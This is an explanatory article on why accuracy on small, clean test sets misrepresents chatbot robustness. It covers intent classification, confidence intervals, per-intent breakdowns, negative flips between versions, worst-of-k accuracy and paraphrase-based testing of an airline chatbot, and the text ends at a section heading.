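# What accuracy on small, clean test sets misses about chatbot robustness

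## How chatbots are scored and what robustness means

A chatbot is a program that people use by conversing with it in text or speech. Airlines, banks and clinics use chatbots to take bookings and answer questions. Before releasing one, they usually want a measure of how well it works, most commonly accuracy, which is the share of test messages the chatbot handles correctly. Robustness is the degree to which a chatbot stays correct when its input varies in ways that should not matter, such as a spelling mistake or an unusual verb.

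Chatbots come in two broad types. A task-based chatbot completes set tasks, such as booking a flight, by following conversation paths that its developers designed. An LLM-based chatbot uses a large language model (LLM) to write its replies. A chatbot's type affects how it can fail and how people can detect the failure.

### From a message to a reply

When an airline customer types "I need to cancel my ticket" to a chatbot, the message is called an utterance and the goal behind it is called an intent. *Assessing the Robustness of Conversational Agents using Paraphrases* (Guichard, Ruane and colleagues, 2019) uses this message as an example and labels its intent "CancellationRequest". A task-based chatbot has to pick the intent from a fixed list. Its developers write the list in advance, with sample utterances for each intent, and a machine-learning model trained on those samples classifies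 what users type. This description holds for most task-based chatbots because the main platforms for building them, Google's Dialogflow, Amazon Lex and the open-source Rasa, share these concepts, according to *Assessing Task-based Chatbots* (Masserini, Clerissi and colleagues, 2026).

Dialogflow gives each candidate intent a confidence score between 0 and 1, according to Google Cloud's *Intent matching*. If the highest score reaches a threshold, the chatbot proceeds with that intent. Otherwise, the message goes to a fallback intent, for which Google Cloud's *Default intents* gives the stock reply "I didn't get that. Can you say it again?" The threshold affects robustness. Google Cloud's *General agent design best practices* warns developers who have little training data against setting it high, because then only near-exact matches to the sample utterances will get through. A customer who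 writes "pls scrap my tkt" may get the fallback reply even though the airline offers what they asked for.

Once a chatbot has identified the user's intent, it needs details. Entities are the kinds of data it can extract from a message, such as a date, a destination or a booking number. "I need to cancel my ticket" doesn't identify the ticket, so the chatbot asks for the missing value, which is called slot filling. It then performs an action, either replying with a fixed line of text or running code that calls an outside service, such as the airline's booking system. Clerissi and Micucci (2026) describe this sequence in *Automated Testing of Task-based Chatbots*. A chatbot can therefore recognise the intent and still cancel the wrong flight, but most of the scores below measure only intent recognition.

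An LLM-based chatbot doesn't need the fixed list. The model generates a reply directly from the message. It may ask for the booking number one time and explain the refund rules first another time, and both replies could be acceptable. Some chatbots combine the two types. *Towards the Assessment of Task-based Chatbots* (Masserini, Clerissi and colleagues, 2025) examined 193 Rasa chatbots selected from GitHub and found that 10% of them call OpenAI services.

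Replies are harder to mark when their wording can vary. Clerissi and Micucci describe two ways of marking replies in Botium, a widely used tool for testing task-based chatbots. The tester can list acceptable replies in a file, and the test passes if the reply matches any of them. Or the tester can name the intent that the message should trigger and ignore the reply's wording. Neither works well for a chatbot that has no intents and can phrase a correct answer in thousands of ways. Testers then rely instead on human judges, a second model as judge, or narrow checks that a program can do. *Quality Assurance of Generative Dialog Models in an Evolving Conversational Agent* (2022), a study of a chatbot for practising Swedish, includes narrow checks that count how often the chatbot repeats a question word for word and how often it stutters. Such counts are reliable, but they miss answers that are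 fluent but wrong.

### Accuracy, precision, recall and F1

Developers usually evaluate a chatbot with messages that people have labelled with the right intent. They set some aside as a test set, train the model on the rest, and compare its choices on the test set with the labels. Rasa has a command that splits the messages into 80% for training and 20% for testing, and a respondent in the *Testing rasa nlu* thread on its user forum insists that the model must not train on the test part. A model that has trained on the test messages could score well from memory alone.

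The following counts are invented. An airline chatbot with three intents receives 100 test messages.

| Correct intent | Chatbot chose "cancel" | Chatbot chose "change" | Chatbot chose "book" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancel | 12 | 6 | 2 | 20 |
| Change | 2 | 27 | 1 | 30 |
| Book | 1 | 0 | 49 | 50 |
| Total | 15 | 33 | 52 | 100 |

Accuracy is the number of correct choices divided by the number of messages, here (12 + 27 + 49) / 100, or 88%. Microsoft's *Evaluation metrics for conversational language understanding models* gives the standard definitions of precision and recall, which are calculated for one intent at a time. Precision is the share of times the chatbot was right when it chose that intent. It chose "cancel" 15 times and was right 12 times, so its precision for "cancel" is 80%. Recall is the share of messages with that intent that the chatbot identified correctly, here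 12 out of 20, or 60%. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is 69% for "cancel". The harmonic mean is closer to the lower of the two values, so a chatbot cannot get a high F1 by doing well on only one.

Accuracy is an aggregate metric that averages results over a whole test set, so an operator who saw only the 88% would not know that the chatbot misclassifies two in five cancellation requests. Its recall is 60% for "cancel", 90% for "change" and 98% for "book". Accuracy also depends on the mix of messages. If the test set had equal numbers of each type, the same chatbot with the same recall would score 83%. Both figures are correct, but they apply to users who send different mixes of messages.

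### Why the test sets are small and clean

Labelling messages takes time and money. Google Cloud's *Training phrases* asks developers to write at least 10 to 20 samples per intent, and many projects have little more to divide between training and testing. Arora and colleagues (2020), in *HINT3*, released data from three chatbots in different trades. One, for a mattress seller, had 328 training messages for 21 intents; another had 471 for 59, about eight each. The standard research collection, CLINC150, is far larger, with 22,500 messages over 150 intents, but each intent has only 100 training, 20 validation and 30 test messages. Larson and colleagues (2019), who introduced it in *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction*, chose 100 as roughly what a team on a limited budget could gather. With so few messages per intent, chance can move a score by several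 points.

The messages also tend to be tidy. Staff or paid crowd workers write many of them to order. For CLINC150, crowd workers rephrased a given request or responded to a scenario. *HINT3* faults collections of this kind for missing slang, the habits of different communities, and the assumptions that users bring from the place where they found the chatbot. Researchers sometimes clean the data on purpose. Guichard and colleagues collected 357 messages for an airline chatbot through a public survey, then kept only the syntactically correct ones. They reasonably wanted to study the effect of rewording without interference from other errors, but this filtering made their test set of 60 messages cleaner than an airline's inbox.

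A random split adds to the problem because it draws the test messages from the same pool as the training messages. In *Benchmarking Commercial Intent Detection Services with Practice-Driven Evaluations*, Qi, Pan and colleagues (2020) attribute scores above 90% on public collections to the many similar, standard queries that occur in both parts. To check, they kept only the five test messages per intent that shared the least vocabulary with the training messages. On CLINC150, the accuracy of BERT-large, a pretrained language model, fell from 97.1% to 89.5%, and Rasa's fell from 89.4% to 68.3%. The team worked at IBM and included IBM's own product in the comparison, but accuracy dropped for every system. From here on, a "clean" test set is one whose messages are well formed and resemble the training data.

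### Variation, failures and faults

A perturbation is a change to an input that should leave the correct answer the same. In *Robustness Testing of Language Understanding in Task-Oriented Dialog*, Liu, Takanobu and colleagues (2020) sort ordinary variation into language variety (vocabulary, spelling, sentence structure), speech characteristics, and noise such as misspellings or background sound. Their examples start from "I want to go to Cambridge." Swapping two words gives "I to want go to Cambridge," and adding hesitation gives "I want to um go to uh Cambridge." They also replace Cambridge with Liverpool, which is a useful test but not a perturbation as defined here, because it changes the correct answer.

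A change in the result is evidence about robustness only if everything except the variation being tested stays fixed. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) applies this to multiple-choice questions for large language models by rewording the question and keeping the answer options in their original order.

Robustness problems can arise without a deliberate attack, in which someone searches for an input that will break the system or make it do something forbidden. Guichard and colleagues say they are not trying to trick the chatbot but to imitate the slang, misspellings and grammatical slips of people who would like it to work. Other tests mix natural input with deliberate attack. Liu and colleagues insert spoken self-corrections ("I want to go to Liverpool, sorry I mean Cambridge"), which real speakers do produce, but they place the correction on the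 destination to fool the model. The failure rate on variants that a tester picked for their difficulty does not estimate the failure rate in use.

If the airline's chatbot answers "I want to scrap my ticket" by offering to book a flight, the wrong reply is a failure. The defect that causes it is a fault. For example, the samples for "cancel" might contain no informal verbs, or the samples for two intents might overlap. One fault can produce hundreds of failures, but it can also go unnoticed if no message triggers it.

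A test oracle determines whether a response passes or fails. *Perfect Is the Enemy of Test Oracle* (Ibrahimzada and Tekinoglu, 2023) describes oracles as relying on a ground truth that can separate correct from buggy behaviour. For a machine-learning system, the labelled data normally serves as that ground truth, but *A Review on Oracle Issues in Machine Learning* (Seca, 2021) points out that the data may misrepresent the problem. If a test message is mislabelled, a chatbot's correct choice is scored as a failure.

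Input-level testing examines how the chatbot behaves on a single input and its variants, and reports which ones fail. Its results can of course be averaged again. Guichard and colleagues define the robustness of a chatbot for an intent *i* as

R_i = |C_i| / |T_i|

where T_i is the set of all variants made from messages of that intent, and C_i is the set of those variants that the chatbot still classifies correctly. If ten cancellation messages have five variants each and the chatbot recognises 40 of the 50, R is 0.8. Only messages that the chatbot got right in their original form enter the count. A chatbot that recognises few cancellation requests could therefore score a perfect 1 on those few, which is why R needs to stand beside accuracy and cannot replace it.

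### What input-level testing claims to add

Proponents of altering existing test inputs claim that it yields many more tests without new labels. Ruane, Faure and colleagues (2018) proposed taking inputs that a chatbot already recognises and rewording them without changing their meaning, so that the right answer is already known. The method that Guichard's team built on this idea produced about 50 candidate paraphrases per message. But programs do not always preserve the meaning. Four human judges looked at 60 paraphrases that the team's software had passed as valid, and for 27 of them no judge agreed that the paraphrase was valid. The team concluded that people should filter the candidates, which means that the method reduces the work of labelling but does not eliminate it. Liu's team did much better with a different generator, and its annotators found the meaning intact in 97% of the paraphrases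 they checked. Even so, *BotSIM* (2022), which presents a toolkit for simulating users of commercial chatbots, suggests that testers may wish to inspect the generated paraphrases by hand, though its reason is that they may carry bias.

A larger claim is that the variants expose failures that the test set misses. Any batch of extra tests will turn up some extra failures, so to support this claim, the variants must find failures that the same effort spent collecting new messages would not.

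Input-level testing is also supposed to show where the fault lies. Guichard and colleagues replace one word or phrase at a time so that they know exactly how each paraphrase arose and can trace a misunderstanding back to the change. If "cancel my ticket" works and "scrap my ticket" fails, the change of verb probably triggered the failure. The developer still has to find out whether the underlying fault is a gap in the samples for "cancel" or an ill-chosen sample under some other intent.

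Variants that a chatbot fails on can also help repair it, because a developer can add them to the training data with their known labels. *Quick Starting Dialog Systems with Paraphrase Generation* (Marceau, Belbahar and colleagues, 2022) proposes using generated paraphrases to train new chatbots, for which collecting real examples is slow. Variants used in training are no longer fit for testing, because a chatbot that passes them after the repair may have learned only those wordings.

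### The case for the average

An operator has reasons to be content with an aggregate metric. An airline cares how many of its customers get what they came for, and an average over messages that represent those customers estimates that. A failure on "scrap my ticket" doesn't matter if nobody writes it. Sugawara and Tsugita (2023), in *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding*, treat a test score as inductive evidence that a system meets its stakeholders' objectives, and they object when critics present failures in particular situations as general inadequacy. The score also takes little effort to get, since Microsoft's platform runs the evaluation automatically after training. Developers aren't limited to one number, either. Rasa's evaluation script has long reported precision, recall and F1 for each intent, which would have revealed the weak "cancel" row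 in the table above without any perturbations.

Averages also allow comparison, and the results of Qi and colleagues give the operator some support here. They ran eight systems on CLINC150, and the rankings on the full test set and on the unfamiliar messages were the same except that two adjacent systems swapped places. A buyer would have chosen the same winner from either. But the gap between best and worst grew from 7.7 points on the full test set to 21.2 on the unfamiliar messages. The lowest-ranked system scored 89% on the full test set but got only about two in three of the unfamiliar messages right. How much that matters depends on how often customers send such messages, and neither test set contains that information.

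## What one accuracy figure from a small test set can show

Suppose the airline's chatbot is tested on 60 messages, as many as Guichard's team used, and picks the right intent for 54 of them. Its developers report an accuracy of 90%. That figure can mislead the airline in three ways. With so few messages, luck may have moved the score. The chatbot may handle one intent badly and the others well, which can't be seen from an average. Customers may also write messages unlike any of the 60. Collecting more messages of the same kind solves only the problem of luck.

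### Too few messages

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats test questions as a random draw from a much larger population of questions that the testers could have asked. The 90% is then an estimate of the chatbot's accuracy on that whole population, and another sixty messages would probably have given a different estimate. The standard error measures how much such estimates vary. For a share p of correct answers to n messages, it is

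SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

which comes to 3.9 percentage points for 54 out of 60. The usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the score, here from 82% to 98%. If testers repeated the whole exercise many times, about 95% of the intervals they calculated should contain the true accuracy.

With small test sets, fewer of them do. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated 80,000 small test sets for which they knew the true accuracy. With 100 questions, the supposed 95% intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time. The usual formula relies on the central limit theorem (the CLT of their title), which promises a bell-shaped spread of averages only for large samples. A perfect score breaks the formula completely. If p is 1, the standard error is zero and the interval has no width, as if ten correct answers out of ten proved that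 the chatbot never errs. Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

For 54 correct answers out of 60, a 95% interval designed for small samples runs from about 80% to 95%. Miller recommends the usual formula, based on the central limit theorem, but he mostly discusses benchmarks with thousands of questions, where Bowyer and colleagues also accept it. At 54 out of 60, the choice between the two methods moves each end of the interval by two or three points.

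The choice of test messages affects accuracy on a single intent more than overall accuracy. If sixty messages cover six intents equally, each intent has ten. Ten correct out of ten still allows an error rate of up to 26% (a one-sided 95% bound). A chatbot that got 26% of such messages wrong would still answer all ten correctly in about one test out of twenty (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). Even with CLINC150's 30 test messages per intent, a perfect score on one intent allows an error rate of nearly 10%.

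A small test set can also miss a rare fault. If 1% of messages trigger a fault, the chance that none of n random messages triggers it is 0.99ⁿ, which is 55% for 60 messages. Developers need 299 messages for a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once. An airline that receives 10,000 messages a day would see it about 100 times a day.

| Test messages | 95% Wilson interval if 90% are correct | Highest error rate still plausible if none fail | Chance of missing a fault that 1% of messages trigger |
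|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% to 98% | 26% | 90% |
| 30 | 74% to 97% | 9.5% | 74% |
| 60 | 80% to 95% | 4.9% | 55% |
| 300 | 86% to 93% | 1.0% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 88% to 92% | 0.3% | under 0.01% |

An LLM-based chatbot's score also depends on luck, because the chatbot may answer the same message correctly once and wrongly the next time. Miller splits the variance of a score into a part that comes from the choice of questions and a part that comes from this randomness. Asking each question several times and averaging the results shrinks only the second part. In his worked example, where the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across questions, asking twice cuts the total variance by a third and asking four times cuts it by half, but no number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds. Miller advises against lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls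 how random its choice of words is, just to steady the score, because this changes the model's behaviour and can bias the result.

### Averages over unlike messages

The airline's 90% could also hide a weak intent, as the earlier 88% hid the trouble with cancellations. If the chatbot gets all 50 messages for five intents right but only 4 of the 10 refund requests, its accuracy is still 54/60, or 90%. A test set ten times larger would give a more precise estimate of overall accuracy, but the chatbot would still fail most refund requests.

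Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues (2023), in *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI*, describe a system that classified faces as male or female. It was right 90% of the time overall, but it misclassified 34.5% of women with darker skin and only 0.8% of men with lighter skin. They also describe a breast-cancer screening system that did better overall than six radiologists but missed several cancers that all six had found.

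Scores for each intent would show the refund problem, but they can miss a weakness that is spread across intents. Suppose two of the ten messages for each intent contain a typo, and the chatbot gets one of those two wrong and everything else right. Every intent then scores 9 out of 10, although accuracy on messages with typos is 50%. To find this out, someone has to mark which messages contain typos, and Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that such annotation takes a lot of labour.

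Small groups can also make an intent look weak by chance, so an operator who looks for the weakest intent will often find one that isn't really weak. If the chatbot's true accuracy is 90% on all six intents, at least one of them will score 7 out of 10 or worse in about 35% of tests. A score of 4 out of 10 is much stronger evidence of a real weakness, because with the same true accuracy, at least one intent would score that low in fewer than one test in a thousand. Burnell and colleagues advise researchers to decide in advance which features to examine, to allow for the number of comparisons they make, and to use large and varied test sets.

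### Changes that cancel out

When developers compare two versions of a chatbot, average accuracy also doesn't show how many answers changed. Suppose an update lowers the score from 90 to 88 correct out of 100. The update may have broken two answers, or it may have broken seven and fixed five others. Customers whose usual request stopped working don't benefit from those five fixes.

Researchers call a broken answer of this kind a negative flip. Schumann, Mansimov and colleagues (2023) counted negative flips in intent classification in *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation*. They trained RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, on 700 messages from the Banking77 collection of banking requests, then trained it again with 300 more, and tested both versions on the same 4,000 messages. Accuracy rose from 82.8% to 86.2%, but 3.0% of the messages, about 120, went from right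 to wrong. The rise in accuracy implies that about 256 went from wrong to right. On MASSIVE, a collection of requests to a virtual assistant, accuracy rose from 81.8% to 83.4%, and 3.3% of messages went from right to wrong. The team also tried starting the second round of training from the old chatbot model instead of the original RoBERTa. On Banking77 this cut negative flips to 1.6% of messages, but accuracy was practically the same, at 86.3%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have had no reason to prefer the better method.

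Such flips are common in other text systems too. Xie, Lai and colleagues (2021), in *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!*, found them across text classification tasks, even after very slight changes to the training process. Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024), in *MUSCLE*, saw more of them when the update brought a smaller gain in accuracy, which is also when an operator might assume that little has changed. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, collected 1,707 published comparisons, each between a compressed model, which stores its numbers less precisely, and its original on one task. The share of questions that only one of the two models got right was typically about five times the net change in accuracy. In 128 of the 145 comparisons where accuracy was identical, the two models still got different questions right. Singh's paper is a single-author preprint about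 benchmark questions, but Schumann's team also found gains and losses cancelling out in the sort of classifier that task-based chatbots use.

A count of broken answers doesn't show that a system has got worse. Kübler and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, note that answers often flip even when nobody has compressed or otherwise optimised the model. They recommend McNemar's test, which ignores the answers that stayed the same and compares how many broke with how many mended. If the update made no difference overall, each changed answer is as likely to have broken as mended. Seven or more breaks out of twelve changes would then occur 39% of the time, so a fall from 90 to 88 is little evidence of decline. Ten or more breaks would occur about 2% of the time, so the developers should take that result seriously.

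Failing to find a decline isn't proof that the versions are equally good, either. Singh asks developers to state in advance how large a difference they would tolerate, and then to test whether the real difference is smaller. The number of messages this takes depends on how many answers change:

n = (2.926 × √d / m)²

where d is the share of messages on which exactly one version is right and m is the tolerated difference. The constant 2.926 gives an 80% chance of confirming equivalence at the usual 5% error level if the versions really are equally accurate. Singh uses 2.486, which gives only about a 60% chance, because the test has to rule out a large difference in both directions. In the airline's example 12 answers out of 100 changed, which happens to match the median in Singh's collection. With d = 0.12 and a tolerance of two points, the airline needs about 2,570 messages, not the 1,855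 that the smaller constant gives.

Testers also need many questions to detect a real difference between two models. In one of Miller's examples, they need about 970 for an 80% chance of detecting a three-point gap. On the same assumptions, sixty questions would reliably detect only gaps of about 12 points or more. Both figures assume that testers give the two models the same questions and compare the answers one by one. Pairing the answers this way removes some of the noise without requiring extra questions, because hard questions tend to be hard for both models.

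### Confident and hesitant errors

Accuracy gives every error the same weight, however confident the chatbot was. If a test counts only the top-ranked intent, two airline chatbots that each get six of sixty messages wrong both score 90%. But the first might give all its wrong choices a confidence above 0.9, while the second gives its wrong choices less than 0.4 and its right ones more than 0.6. If both ask customers to rephrase when confidence is below 0.5, the second would do so only for the six messages it got wrong, while the first might cancel six bookings by mistake.

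How well a model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones varies a good deal. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) studied a related question, whether low confidence in a correct answer predicts that a newer version of the model will get the question wrong. They paired questions that only the old version got right with questions that both versions got right. Across five updates of open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the old version was less confident on the question the new version got wrong in 74% to 84% of pairs on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, and in 44% to 64% on HumanEval, a small set of programming tasks. Guessing would give 50%. Sheng and Lu did not test chatbots, but choosing an intent from a fixed list resembles multiple choice more than programming, so confidence may be more useful in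 a task-based chatbot than in one that writes its own replies.

### Messages unlike those customers send

Neither a larger test set nor a finer breakdown helps if customers send kinds of message that the test set lacks. Accuracy in use is a weighted sum over types of message:

A = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₖaₖ

Here aᵢ is the chatbot's accuracy on type i and wᵢ is that type's share of real traffic, so the weights add up to 1. Suppose the chatbot gets 95% of tidy messages right and 70% of untidy ones, and 30% of traffic is untidy. Its accuracy in use is 0.7 × 95 + 0.3 × 70 = 87.5%, while its accuracy on a clean test set would be 95%.

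A larger set of clean messages would be more misleading in one respect. With 10,000 of them, the 95% interval would run from about 94.6% to 95.4%, which looks authoritative but excludes the true figure by seven points. A confidence interval describes only the population that the testers drew from, so an interval calculated from clean messages applies only to clean messages. Burnell and colleagues make the same point with the face classifier, whose accuracy would rise sharply on a test set of light-skinned faces although the system had not changed.

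If the airline knows that 30% of its traffic is untidy but has never tested any of it, then by the formula, accuracy in use could be anywhere from 66.5% to 96.5%. Testing thirty untidy messages would narrow this range more than testing thousands of extra tidy ones. If the chatbot got 21 of the thirty right, the Wilson interval for its accuracy on untidy messages would be wide, from 52% to 83%. But untidy messages make up only 30% of traffic, so overall accuracy would be between about 82% and 92%, if the other figures are right.

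If the airline instead knows both accuracies but not the shares, it can work out how much untidy traffic it could tolerate. To reach 90% overall, no more than 20% of its traffic can be untidy. The airline would have to sample its customers' messages to find out whether the real share is within that limit. The accuracy on untidy messages is itself an average over typos, slang, fragments and much else, so the airline may need to divide messages into more than two types.

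### Robustness around one message and across all of them

A weighted average still doesn't show whether the chatbot would have understood a particular customer if they had phrased their request differently. That is a question of local robustness. Izza and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*, call a classifier κ locally robust at an input v if κ(x) = κ(v) for every input x within a chosen distance ε of v. Distance is harder to define for sentences than for lists of numbers, so chatbot testers can instead use a set of permitted variants, such as all the versions of a message with one letter missing.

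This definition only requires the answer to stay the same when a request is reworded. A chatbot that mistakes "I need to cancel my ticket" for a booking request, however the customer words it, still meets the definition. To find out whether a chatbot serves customers well, testers also have to check that its answers are correct.

Global robustness extends the requirement to every possible input. "Do not cancel my ticket" and "Do now cancel my ticket" differ by one letter but call for opposite actions. A chatbot that met a global one-letter requirement would have to treat them alike, and so would get one of them wrong. Limiting the requirement to variants with the same meaning avoids this contradiction, but then somebody must judge the meaning of every variant, and nobody can list them all. *RobOT* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) describes global robustness as sound in theory but extremely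 hard to test, and instead uses an empirical measure, accuracy on altered versions of a fixed set of inputs. The paper uses deliberate attacks to make the alterations, but testers can calculate the same measure with typos or paraphrases.

Average accuracy over altered inputs can hide how many inputs fail in at least one variant. Worst-of-k accuracy, the share of inputs that the chatbot answers correctly in all k variants, is stricter. Suppose each message has ten variants and each variant fails 5% of the time, independently of the others. Average accuracy is 95%, but worst-of-10 accuracy is about 60%, because the chance that all ten variants of a message succeed is 0.95¹⁰.

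Failures on variants of one message are rarely independent, because the variants share most of their words and their intent. If the chatbot has no training samples with the verb "scrap", it is likely to fail on every variant that keeps "scrap". At one extreme, 5% of messages fail in all their variants and the rest never fail, so average and worst-of-10 accuracy are both 95%. At the other, the failures fall on as many messages as possible, one each, and worst-of-10 accuracy drops to 50% while the average stays at 95%. In a more plausible mixture, variants fail 1% of the time for nine messages in ten and 41% of the time for the tenth, which gives the same average and a worst-of-10 accuracy of about 81%. Testers therefore can't calculate worst-of-k accuracy from the average and have to group the results by message.

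Miller measured how much related questions overlap in the information they provide. One of his examples, MGSM, has 250 school mathematics problems, each in ten languages, for a total of 2,500 questions. When he allowed for the relation between translations, the standard error was 1.9 times the figure for independent questions, so the 2,500 questions gave about as much precision as 700 independent ones. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, the standard error was three times the figure for independent questions. Paraphrases of one customer message are probably at least as closely related as translations of one problem. For the ten cancellation messages with five variants each that gave R = 0.8 earlier, the 95% interval for 40 correct out of 50 would be 67% to 89% if all the variants were independent. It would be 49% to 94% if variants of the same message always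 succeeded or failed together, because the test would then amount to 8 successes out of 10.

Worst-of-k accuracy also falls as k rises. If each variant independently has a 5% chance of failure, it is 77% for five variants and 36% for twenty, so scores for different values of k aren't comparable. If an LLM-based chatbot fails at random 5% of the time on any message, sending the same message ten times will also give a worst-of-10 accuracy of about 60%, even though the wording never changed. Testers can check for this by sending the unaltered message k times as well. Only the difference between the two results is evidence about sensitivity to wording.

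Testing variants of a message cannot prove that a chatbot is robust. The chatbot may handle ten variants and fail on the eleventh, and testers who sample will never try most of the wordings that customers could use. Izza and Marques-Silva state that sampling can give probabilistic guarantees but not absolute ones, and they call efforts to certify robustness futile. Accuracy on a clean test set has the same limit, because the test set is also a sample and usually covers even less variety.

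Testers can still learn a lot from a sample of variants. A single valid variant that fails is enough to disprove local robustness at that message. If testers draw 299 variants of a message at random and none fails, they can conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1% of such variants fail, by the same arithmetic as for the rare fault. This conclusion holds only for the kind of variant their method produces, so a generator that never writes "scrap" gives no information about "scrap". When the kind of change is very narrow, testers can try every variant. For example, "I need to cancel my ticket" has 26 characters including spaces, so there are 26 ways to delete one. If the chatbot always gives the same answer to the same text, testing all 26 shows whether any typo of this kind makes it fail on this message.

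### What better reporting alone would cure

The airline could learn much more from its sixty results without running another test. From an accuracy interval of 80% to 95%, managers could see that a two-point change means little. A table of results by intent would show that the chatbot handled 4 out of 10 refund messages correctly. If the developers kept the result for each message, they could list the messages that an update had broken and compare versions message by message.

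Few researchers publish results in this form. Burnell and colleagues cite a 2018 analysis in which only 4% of papers at leading AI venues fully reported their evaluation results. They want researchers to break down performance by features likely to affect it, build benchmarks that vary those features systematically, and release every system's result on each test instance, along with the instance's labels and annotations. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) observes that every benchmark run already produces results for each instance, but evaluators routinely discard them after calculating the average. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts different benchmarks on a common scale, used average scores because results for individual questions were unavailable for many benchmarks. Singh audited 16 claims that a compressed model was as good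 as its original. None stated in advance how large a difference would be acceptable, and none came with question-by-question results for the relevant tasks.

Burnell and colleagues mention several reasons researchers hold results back: the work of cleaning and documenting the data, the fear that others will find flaws or publish first, and in some cases privacy. An airline has a strong privacy reason not to publish its customers' messages, but it can get most of the benefit without publishing anything, since its own developers are the people who need the file.

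Detailed records would also explain some contradictions between scores. *Every Eval Ever* (2026), which proposes a shared format for recording the program and settings behind each result, gives the example of LLaMA 65B, a large language model that scored 63.7 on the MMLU benchmark with one testing program and 48.8 with another. In a small exploratory check, Singh changed only the rule that extracts the final answer from a model's text, and the model's score on a set of mathematics problems rose from 23.2% to 56.6%, even though its output was the same. Such differences come from the test oracle, and confidence intervals don't account for them.

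Better reporting cannot show how the chatbot handles kinds of messages that nobody tested. If all sixty test messages are tidy, an interval, a table of intents and a complete file of answers will describe in detail how it handles tidy messages. They won't show how it handles "pls scrap my tkt", or how many customers write like that. The airline can estimate how many do from a sample of its real traffic. To find out which changes of wording make the chatbot fail, the testers have to alter messages and run them.

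## Experiments that reword or distort messages to task-based chatbots

Around 2018, researchers began systematically altering messages to task-based chatbots, starting with single-word swaps in requests to a small airline chatbot. By 2024 they had added typos, hesitations, simulated speech recognition errors and dialect grammar, and some were altering thousands of messages at a time. The systems they tested range from a commercial intent classifier to BERT and GPT-2, an early language model that generates text. All are far smaller than the models behind current LLM-based chatbots, which need to be tested separately.

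### Synonyms for an airline chatbot

Ruane's team proposed BoTest in 2018, and Guichard and colleagues evaluated it a year later. BoTest rewords a message by replacing one word at a time with a synonym, adjusting the synonym's ending to fit the sentence. It skips very common words such as "the". It takes generic synonyms from WordNet, a lexical database of English, and changes "i need to book a flight" to "i need to reserve a flight", for example. It takes informal synonyms from Oxford's online thesaurus, which labels words by register, and changes "is it possible to cancel my booking" to "is it doable to cancel my booking".

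Many synonyms don't suit the sentence, because a word such as "book" has several meanings. The program therefore gives each candidate six scores, based partly on how probable a language model rates the sentence, how many web pages contain it, and whether the synonym reappears when software translates the original into French and back. A genetic algorithm weighted the scores to match the choices of fluent English speakers. On the training data, 61% of the candidates the program accepted were good, but it rejected 85% of the good ones.

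Guichard's team tried this on AirlineBot, a chatbot they built with LUIS, Microsoft's service for intent recognition. AirlineBot had six intents, with ten training messages and ten test messages for each, all from the team's public survey. It got 51 of the 60 test messages right, or 85%. The team then sent it paraphrases of its training messages. The table gives recall for each intent.

| Intent | Ordinary test messages | Generic paraphrases | Informal paraphrases |
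|---|---|---|---|
| BookFlight | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CancelFlight | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.26 |
| ChangeFlight | 0.90 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| CheckTime | 1.00 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| CheckWeather | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| FindFlight | 0.70 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

CancelFlight did worst, and AirlineBot mistook many of the reworded cancellations for bookings. The failures on generic paraphrases seem to come from verbs such as "delete" and "invalidate", and those on informal paraphrases from "nix", "scrub" and "axe". Each of these paraphrases differs by one substitution from a message in the chatbot's training data. The score of 0.80 is based on ten test messages, which leaves an interval from about 0.49 to 0.94, so chance could explain the drop to 0.55 but hardly the drop to 0.26.

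A few unfamiliar verbs could account for most of the failures reflected in the 0.26 figure. The two paraphrase sets contained 80 cancellation requests in total, all made from ten originals, and the program can offer the same substitutes wherever "cancel" appears. The result is useful to a developer because it identifies verbs that the training data lacks. It is much less useful to an airline that wants to know how many customers the chatbot will fail, because the figure depends on how many informal verbs the thesaurus lists.

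FindFlight showed the opposite pattern. AirlineBot recognised all 27 paraphrases but only 7 of the 10 ordinary messages. BookFlight and CheckWeather also scored higher on both paraphrase sets than on the test set, probably because the paraphrases shared nearly all their words with the chatbot's training messages, whereas the test messages had no such link to the training data. An airline that tested only with these paraphrases would have found no problem with FindFlight.

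Guichard and colleagues also paraphrased the test messages, which the chatbot had not trained on, and calculated their robustness score R, the share of variants that stay correct when the original was correct. For CancelFlight, R was 0.72 with generic synonyms and 0.36 with informal ones, the same weakness as before. For CheckWeather, R was 0.84 with generic synonyms and 0.89 with informal ones, although AirlineBot had recognised every CheckWeather paraphrase made from training messages. The team recommends starting from unseen messages because doing so revealed these failures, as well as others caused by writing errors. FindFlight scored 1.00 with both kinds of synonym, but only because R leaves out the three messages that AirlineBot had already got wrong.

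The team argues that paraphrases can uncover weaknesses that new test messages might miss. The cancellation verbs support this, since a developer who saw two failures in ten messages would not have discovered the problem with "nix" or "axe". But the ten ordinary FindFlight messages exposed a weakness that none of the FindFlight paraphrases revealed, so neither kind of test could have replaced the other.

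### When a paraphrase is a fair test

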